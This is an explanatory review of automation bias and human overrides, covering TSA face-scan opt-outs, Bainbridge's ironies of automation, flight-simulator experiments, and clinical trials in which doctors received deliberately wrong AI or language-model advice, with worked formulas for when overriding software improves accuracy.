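At American airport security checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a camera to compare a traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. Travellers can decline the scan and have an officer check the document by eye instead. Miller (2026), in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, reported in late November that travellers could still decline, almost certainly without major repercussions.

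The option to decline a face check is of little use to travellers who do not know about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, investigated the TSA's face checks for six years. In May 2025 it concluded that the agency, which was planning to extend the checks to 430 airports, needed to be more open and improve its procedures, according to The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports*. The board found that signs and officers' instructions had often failed to make clear that the check was voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. It wanted travellers to be "given a meaningful opportunity" to opt out. Its report mentions that an officer wrongly told US Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause a delay.

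In a survey of hundreds of travellers at 91 airports by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, 99% indicated that officers had not told them they could opt out. Some who tried to opt out described hostile treatment. Half of the travellers did not report seeing a sign, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). People with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond, so the 99% is not a reliable estimate for all travellers. But the official review found the same problem, and a biased sample alone seems unlikely to explain such a high figure.

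The number of people who opt out would be a poor measure of how many object to the scan, because it leaves out objectors who thought the scan was compulsory or expected that opting out would make them miss a flight.

Travellers who know they can opt out of face scanning may still lack the facts to decide. In 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found a "significant weakness" in how well the technology protects passengers' privacy. The details are classified, as Cope and Ladun (2026) note in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*, published on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The published summary concerns data protection and does not assess how opting out works.

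Opting out also raises a security problem that false rejections do not. An impostor who expects the camera to catch him can decline the scan and have an officer check him instead, so the officer's check by eye has to be good enough on its own. For online services, NIST requires the checks on each route an applicant can take to add up to comparable assurance, because impostors will otherwise choose the weakest route.

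Biometric Update also reports on a bill in Congress that would make identity checks by a person the default at airports. Travellers would no longer need to know that they could refuse facial recognition, but officers would have to compare many more faces without software.

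## Why people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

Officers' skill at comparing faces without software depends partly on how much they still practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. The remaining operators had to watch for faults and step in when something went wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

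Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching a screen may have lost the timing needed to keep the process steady, and will need it just when something unusual is happening. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of supervisors would lack the skills of the first, who had once run the plants by hand.

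Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who can then do little more than ask whether each decision looks acceptable as it happens.

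She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, and building systems that fail obviously. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Her paper is about continuous processes, and not all of it applies to hospitals and borders. A passport officer decides one case at a time and doesn't need to know what happened in the previous half hour. But the points about fading skills and long, uneventful watching apply to an officer who monitors a row of gates.

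People can also rely on automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called excessive reliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. They blamed some misuse and disuse on designers and managers who automate tasks without considering the people left to do the rest. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground. The paper illustrates disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

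### The flight experiments

Cases like the Royal Majesty cannot show whether people do worse with automation than without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students fly a simple simulator with or without a computer that told them what to do. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a particular button when they passed a marker on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who wasn't looking could miss the event.

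Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
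| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last six events show errors of commission. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about two times in three, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce, against 3% for students without it. (The report does not give the unaided group's score on the six wrong instructions. The figure in the table is what remains after subtracting the other scores from the total.)

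In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better overall than students without it, but worse on the 12 events that the aid got wrong. The abstract's claim that unaided students outperformed aided ones is true for those 12 events but not overall. Each correct prompt raised the aided students' average score by about an eighth of an event, and each fault lowered it by about half an event. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if its accuracy had fallen from 88% to about 80%, although students might have relied less on a worse aid.

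Excessive faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain these errors, because the students underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Yet the aided group did not find the work easier or steer any better, so it isn't clear that they used the attention they saved well.

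In a second experiment, Skitka tested several possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made a significant difference. Students who were taught beforehand about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had the usual training. No remedy reduced the number of missed events.

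The students took part for course credit and had only brief training, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of professionals. The comparison between groups is more informative, because both groups saw the same gauges and only one had the aid.

### Where attention goes

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that errors like these come largely from how people divide their attention. Researchers had studied automation bias separately from *complacency*, in which people stop monitoring an automated system closely, but Parasuraman and Manzey thought the two overlapped.

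In their explanation, a person has several things to do and an aid that is usually right. Checking the aid takes attention away from the other tasks and rarely turns up a mistake, so the person checks less often. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, which seems to confirm that the checks were unnecessary. When the aid fails to announce something, the person isn't looking at the gauge that would have shown it. When the aid gives a wrong instruction, the person may act without checking, or may look at the gauge without taking in what it shows.

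This account fits the students' behaviour better than blind trust does. A student could believe that the aid was wrong one time in five and still find it too much trouble to check every instruction while steering. It may also explain why telling people to verify has little effect, since they have no more attention to give than before. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also susceptible to complacency, and that practice alone doesn't overcome it.

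Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies in which people had only one task, usually a diagnosis, and still found automation bias. It tended to occur when the advice was hard to verify. This matters for hospitals because checking a computer's reading of a scan may take as much effort as reading the scan unaided, whereas Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge. But few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

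### The evidence from clinical decision support

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), includes a systematic review of automation bias, which she and her colleagues also published as a journal article. The article covered 74 studies from health care and other fields, but she could combine the results of only four. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were handwritten or produced by a computer.

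When the computer's advice was wrong, people who had it made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. In Goddard's pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In absolute terms, it added about 12 wrong decisions per 100 to the roughly 42 that people would have made anyway.

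The interval also understates how uncertain the estimate is. Thirty doctors in one study made 360 of the 834 decisions, and the calculation appears to treat each decision as independent. The nurses' study compared two kinds of order, which is not quite the same as comparing advice with no advice. None of the four studies tested pop-up alerts, so the 26% is not evidence of how doctors respond to them.

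A more direct measure is how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the software. In four other studies that Goddard reviewed, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The software often helped more than it harmed. In one study, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found the same 7% rate among 28 pathology experts. These percentages depend on how often the advice was wrong and how often people were right to begin with, so similar figures don't necessarily mean people were equally susceptible to wrong advice.

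Goddard also looked for things that raise or lower the bias:

- **Experience and confidence.** People with less experience of the task tended to rely more on the software, but they also had the most to gain from it. Doctors who were less sure of their own diagnosis accepted more advice. Long experience with a particular system could make people monitor it less closely.
- **Reliability.** People tended to be more complacent about a system that was very reliable but not perfect. An obviously unreliable one sometimes kept them alert.
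- **Presentation.** People were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. They did better when the system showed its confidence in each piece of advice, or described the situation without telling them what to do.
- **Accountability.** In two studies, making people answerable for their decisions made them more vigilant. A third found no such effect, although people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

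Many of these findings come from one or two experiments, often outside medicine, so they are better used as ideas to test than as design rules.

Later reviews have mostly refined these ideas rather than replaced the 26% estimate. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses a bowtie diagram, a safety engineering method that puts an unwanted event in the middle, with causes on one side, consequences on the other and safeguards in between. The diagram helps a hospital look for missing safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well existing ones work.

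Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure increased people's dependence on automation and others in which it reduced it. In their own experiment, the pathologists did not switch to wrong answers more often when they were short of time, but their mistakes were larger. Some of these results, but not all, support the FDA's claim that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

A newer concern is that a language model's fluent, confident answers may sound more reliable than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

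### When most alarms are false

Doctors in Seoul overrode more than nine alerts in ten, which automation bias doesn't explain. Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were a common cause of disuse of automation. They traced many false alarms to designers who had not considered the *base rate*, or how common the problem is among the cases the system checks.

Suppose an alarm detects a share *s* of true cases and goes off by mistake in a share *a* of the others. If the base rate is *b*, the share of alarms that are true is

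*sb* / [*sb* + *a*(1 − *b*)].

The table applies this to a hypothetical alarm that catches 90% of true cases and goes off by mistake for 5% of other patients, varying only the base rate.

| Patients with the condition, out of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The alarm is equally sensitive in every row, but when the condition is rare, false alarms about the many healthy patients outnumber the true alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even if a warning system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false.

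Whether it is reasonable to ignore such alarms depends on how long a check takes and what it might prevent. In the bottom row, a doctor has to check about 56 alarms to find one true case. At two minutes each, that takes nearly two hours. The time would be well spent if the condition were deadly and treatable, but probably not if the alarm concerned a mild side effect. A doctor with other patients waiting may reasonably decide that the time would do more good if spent on them.

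Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. The paper also cites work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. Designers who try to catch almost every problem can therefore end up with a system that doesn't help, because its users have learned to ignore it.

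The same doctor can ignore alarms and still depend too much on the system. In the bottom row, about 9,500 patients set off no alarm, and only one of them has the condition. A doctor who learns from experience will correctly conclude that an alarm means little and that silence is almost always safe. Goddard cites a distinction between *compliance*, how people respond when a system calls for action, and *reliance*, how they behave when it indicates that all is well. False alarms can reduce compliance while reliance stays high. Such a doctor would dismiss most drug alerts and also overlook a dangerous combination that no rule covers.

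Even without false alarms, people tend to give good advice too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people usually move their estimate only about 30% of the way towards someone else's. Moving halfway would generally make sense when the advice is well-meant and independent.

### When overriding helps

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the idea that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the greatest gains or the smallest losses. Simple arithmetic shows when this is the case for a yes-or-no decision.

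Let *p* be the probability that the system's output is right. The person rejects wrong outputs at a rate *c* and right outputs at a rate *f*. A final decision can be right in two ways: the system was right and the person accepted its output, or the system was wrong and the person rejected it. The accuracy of the two together is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Accepting everything would give an accuracy of *p*. Overrides improve on that only if the wrong outputs they correct, (1 − *p*)*c*, outnumber the right outputs they spoil, *pf*. Rearranged, the condition is

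*c*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The ratio on the left measures how well the person tells wrong outputs from right ones. The ratio on the right is the number of right outputs for every wrong one, so the more accurate the system is, the better the person must be at telling them apart. The table shows the effect for someone who catches half of the system's errors.

| System accuracy (*p*) | *c*/*f* must exceed | Most right outputs the person can reject without lowering accuracy | Accuracy if the person rejects 5% of right outputs |
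|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 5.6% | 90.5% |
| 0.923 | about 12 | 4.2% | 91.5% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.05% | 95.0% |

With the first system, this person corrects slightly more errors than they introduce. With the third, they raise the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 50 in 1,000. Even someone who caught every error would make that system worse by rejecting more than about one right output in 1,000. Errors also tend to be harder to catch when they are rarer, because people have less reason to keep checking. People who compare faces, for example, miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Reviewers of the most accurate systems therefore need to be the most discerning, even though they get the least practice at catching errors.

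Skitka's aided students did not meet the condition. The aid gave 88 right instructions and six wrong ones, so *c*/*f* had to exceed about 14.7. The students rejected 35% of the wrong instructions and failed to carry out about 5.6% of the right ones, a ratio of about six. They would have handled 88 of those 94 events correctly by always obeying the aid, but they averaged about 85. Their checks were useful mainly for events the aid did not announce, more than half of which they caught.

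The value of *p* has to come from the cases the person reviews, because a system's overall accuracy can be very different. A prescribing system may be right to raise no alert for thousands of orders, but the doctor responds only to the alerts it raises. In the Seoul sample, 28 of the 376 alerts with a clear verdict were right, so *p* was about 0.07. The doctors needed a *c*/*f* of only 0.08 to improve on obeying every alert, and they achieved about 1.8. They were right in 94% of these cases, but ignoring every alert would have been right in 93%, so their ability to pick out the good alerts added very little.

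Overriding is harder to justify when there are more than two options, since a person who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. For overrides to improve accuracy, the person must be several times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one if the system is usually right. That required ratio doubles if the replacement is right only half the time. For a system with 90% accuracy, it rises from nine to 18.

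### When one error is worse than the other

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed poisoning is worse than an unnecessary change of antibiotic. Suppose that rejecting a right output does *R* times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. Overrides then do more good than harm only if

*c*/*f* > *R* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If accepting a wrong output is 1,000 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, *R* is 0.001, and the required ratio for the system with 99.9% accuracy falls from 999 to just under one. Almost anyone who can tell good outputs from bad ones even slightly would then do some net good, despite spoiling many more outputs than they corrected. If rejecting a right output is the more harmful error, overrides can raise accuracy and still leave people worse off. The Seoul doctors made 340 correct overrides and 15 mistaken ones in the sample, so their overrides did net good unless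 a mistaken one was, on average, more than about 23 times as harmful as obeying a wrong alert.

The earlier passport gate example shows how much can depend on *R*. The software refuses about 100 honest people and one impostor, and an officer who admits them all raises accuracy but makes the gate useless. If admitting an impostor is 1,000 times as harmful as turning away an honest traveller, *c*/*f* has to exceed ten for overrides to do more good than harm. An officer who admits 95% of the honest people would then have to admit fewer than 9.5% of the impostors.

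## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice

Many experimenters study overrides by giving clinicians cases with known answers, along with advice that is right for some cases and deliberately wrong for others. They then see what the clinicians decide.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six *vignettes*, short written descriptions of patients. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted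 errors for three of the six vignettes.

Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

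These averages cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians who got wrong advice scored about 62% on the cases where it was given, 23 points below the comparison group. They would also have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, so the wrong advice often failed to mislead them. But only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who did was presumably larger, since wrong advice could not mislead physicians who never read it.

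The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it. The same team has since tested reminders meant to make physicians more careful, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

The first trial also had no group that worked without the model, so the gap between its groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, American doctors averaged 75% with ordinary reference sources. If the physicians in Pakistan would also have scored 75% without the model, right advice raised their scores by about 10 points and wrong advice lowered them by about 13. A model that was wrong half the time would then have left their average score roughly unchanged.

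But that baseline comes from different doctors and cases, and the benefit of a model varies between trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. The model did well on its own, so the doctors evidently left a lot of good advice unused.

### Whether the source matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. They argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and that the right response to advice depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the doctor.

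A simple case shows why relative accuracy matters. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *d*, the software is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the software is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *p*)].

If the doctor is right 75% of the time and the software 90%, the software is right in three out of four disagreements. If the software's accuracy drops to 50%, it is right in only one out of four. Always deferring to the software would be sensible in the first case but a bad choice in the second.

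The physicians in Pakistan had no way of knowing that someone had altered half of the recommendations to make them wrong. Deferring to the model might have served them well if its answers had been left unaltered. But a doctor knows more than how accurate she and the model are on average. She can check whether the suggested diagnosis fits the patient's symptoms, which should catch some errors that always deferring would miss.

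In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already tested whether the source of advice makes a difference. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. People had written all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

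Both groups of doctors did much worse when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, yet they relied on it just as much. Doctors' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how much they rely on its advice.

These results support the reply's first point, but they don't show whether doctors would treat a fluent chatbot as they treated a one-line diagnosis in 2021. One later experiment suggests that they might trust it less. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students gave less weight to feedback attributed to ChatGPT than people usually give to advice.

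Gaube and colleagues also counted how many doctors rejected both wrong diagnoses and how many got both cases wrong. Among radiologists, about 28% fell into each group. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case right, luck alone would put 25% of them in each group, so two cases per doctor are too few to identify the ones who need extra training.

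### Mammograms with and without a baseline

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

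The first two columns of figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The last column is their average, weighted by the experiment's 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

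A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and followed most of the wrong ones. These are the two kinds of mistake balanced in the override formula, and both groups made them in the same session.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. As with the gap in Pakistan, it is therefore unclear how much of the drop from about 80% to 20% came from the harm of a wrong suggestion and how much from the absence of a right one.

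*Automation bias in action*, published by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in July 2026, supplied the missing baseline and used errors that a commercial product had actually made. The participants were ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score.

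The software had missed 14 cancers. Readers found a median of 71% of them without the software and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the images in these cases slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods with the software. This fits the theory that people stop searching where the software shows nothing, though the changes were small. The average fixation, for example, shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

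In another 14 cases, the software marked areas on mammograms of healthy women. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with AI, up from 21% without it, even though following the marks would have led them to recall more women for further tests. In one case, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did after seeing three marks with scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured them.

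The later work confirms that wrong output can make experienced readers miss cancers they would otherwise find. Unlike the earlier work, it found that readers dismissed false alarms fairly well. The researchers concluded that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers without adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. The study was small, and everyone read without AI first, so practice could have improved their second reading. That would make the software look more helpful on false alarms and less harmful on missed cancers.

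### Three measures of the effect

Researchers report the effect of wrong advice in at least three ways, which can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose a doctor gets wrong advice on 100 cases and answers each case before and after reading the advice.

| Doctor's answer | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 48 |
| The same wrong answer as the advice | 15 | 37 |
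| A different wrong answer | 25 | 15 |

The doctor gave up 12 right answers and ten other wrong answers for the one in the advice. The three measures are then:

- **Accuracy under wrong advice** is 48%, down from 60%.
- **The share of wrong advice followed** appears to be 37%, but the doctor already held the same wrong view in 15 of those 37 cases.
- **Correct answers abandoned** come to 12 out of 60, or 20%.

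The last figure is smaller if a researcher divides by every case in the experiment. If the experiment also included 400 cases in which the advice was right, the 12 cases would be 2.4% of all 500.

Doctors who appear to follow wrong software advice may often have made the same mistake without it, because a case the software gets wrong may well mislead doctors too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a trial published in 2026, software suggested diagnoses while doctors interviewed simulated patients. When the software was wrong and doctors could see its suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases. When the software ran but doctors could not see its suggestion, they gave that diagnosis in 40.4%. The difference of 16.5 points was not statistically significant.

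In a study from Milan, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms under three conditions in sequence, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that they followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time. That figure counts only changed decisions, so it is better evidence of influence than an agreement rate would be.

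In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts abandoned a correct answer after seeing an AI prediction. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular DNA test. The AI was a working system whose predictions were accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest.

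In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38. The 7% rate of automation bias is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, including many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some experts with estimates near 25% might have crossed the line on a second look without any AI.

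By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Both can happen because a small shift in an estimate near the cutoff changes the verdict, while a large improvement far from the cutoff does not.

The experiment also measured anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, an expert who first thought 20% of the cells were tumour cells and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%, crossing the threshold without adopting the AI's answer. The weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48, when experts had a ten-second countdown. More experienced experts changed their estimates less.

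Counting the correct answers clinicians abandon after seeing AI advice can overstate how many errors the software caused. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original, correct diagnosis, so wrong advice did not cause the change.

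The same study also shows how clinicians respond when the software is usually right. Clinicians and the AI initially disagreed in 499 cases. Clinicians accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these, and 16 of those decisions were wrong. They rejected it in the other 104, and 71 of their diagnoses were wrong. The AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71 cases, but clinicians probably missed more correct diagnoses by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

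### When patients' results contradict the software

In most of these experiments, clinicians never learn whether their decisions were right. But a doctor on a ward sees whether patients recover, and might gradually notice that the software is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), in two experiments with 223 doctors recruited online.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

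| | First experiment: drug works | Second experiment: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

This design doesn't need a group without AI. The two sets of patients differed only in their labels, so the labels must have caused the difference in treatment. In the first experiment, patients with the wrong label missed out on a drug that would have helped them. In the second, doctors believed the labels and rated a useless drug as moderately effective. The team had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with members of the public.

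The doctors' choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three to show what happened without the drug. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, against 48% of the others. A doctor who looked only at recoveries would have thought the labels were right, but the difference arose because a larger share of the "highly sensitive" group got the drug. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

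This explanation fits the second experiment less well. Recovery in that experiment did not depend on treatment, and doctors could have learned that the drug was useless by withholding it more often. Doctors who gave it to more patients tended to rate it more highly, though the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

Vinas and colleagues point out that following the labels may have been reasonable. Nobody told the doctors whether the system had been validated, and because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. Doctors also learn to respect established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the first few patients than for the sixtieth, and it doesn't explain why the doctors' ratings of the drug stayed so far from the results they had seen.

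In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than others did. A questionnaire about trust would not have identified who was at risk of following wrong advice, as with the radiologists who disparaged AI advice but used it anyway.

### Students and experienced clinicians

Experience helped in the mammography and pathology experiments, which suggests that students would be especially vulnerable. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI explanations and one saw misleading ones.

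Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. Because one group had no AI, the drop can be attributed to the misleading explanations themselves rather than to the loss of correct ones. The trial in Pakistan was ambiguous on this point.

Students did better with a chatbot that had not been set up to give wrong advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and did not change for the other 94. Weaker students gained the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the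 change was for the better. The study had no comparison group, and some students might have revised their rankings on a second attempt without the chatbot.

Experience may sometimes fully protect doctors from wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a language model explained its diagnoses. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the model was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

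That is hard to reconcile with the 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had both medical degrees and training in AI. The difficulty of the cases may explain the difference, because a doctor who recognises the disease at once has little need for advice. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice misled doctors much more on some X-rays than on others, especially those with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Experience probably protects doctors from wrong advice on cases they could have solved alone.

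### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Experimenters deliberately include many errors because studying rare ones would take too many cases. The advice was wrong in half of the cases in Pakistan, 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the 2023 experiment and a quarter of the chest X-rays. The combined results for right and wrong advice are therefore little help in deciding whether a hospital should use the software.

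The separate effects are more useful. If right advice raises accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *h*, the software improves accuracy as long as the share of wrong advice stays below

*g* / (*g* + *h*).

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve accuracy overall if it was wrong less than about 74% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points with wrong advice, that threshold would be about 58%. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study of general practitioners diagnosing skin problems, right advice raised accuracy by 13.2 points in everyday cases and wrong advice lowered it by 24, which would put the threshold at about 35%.

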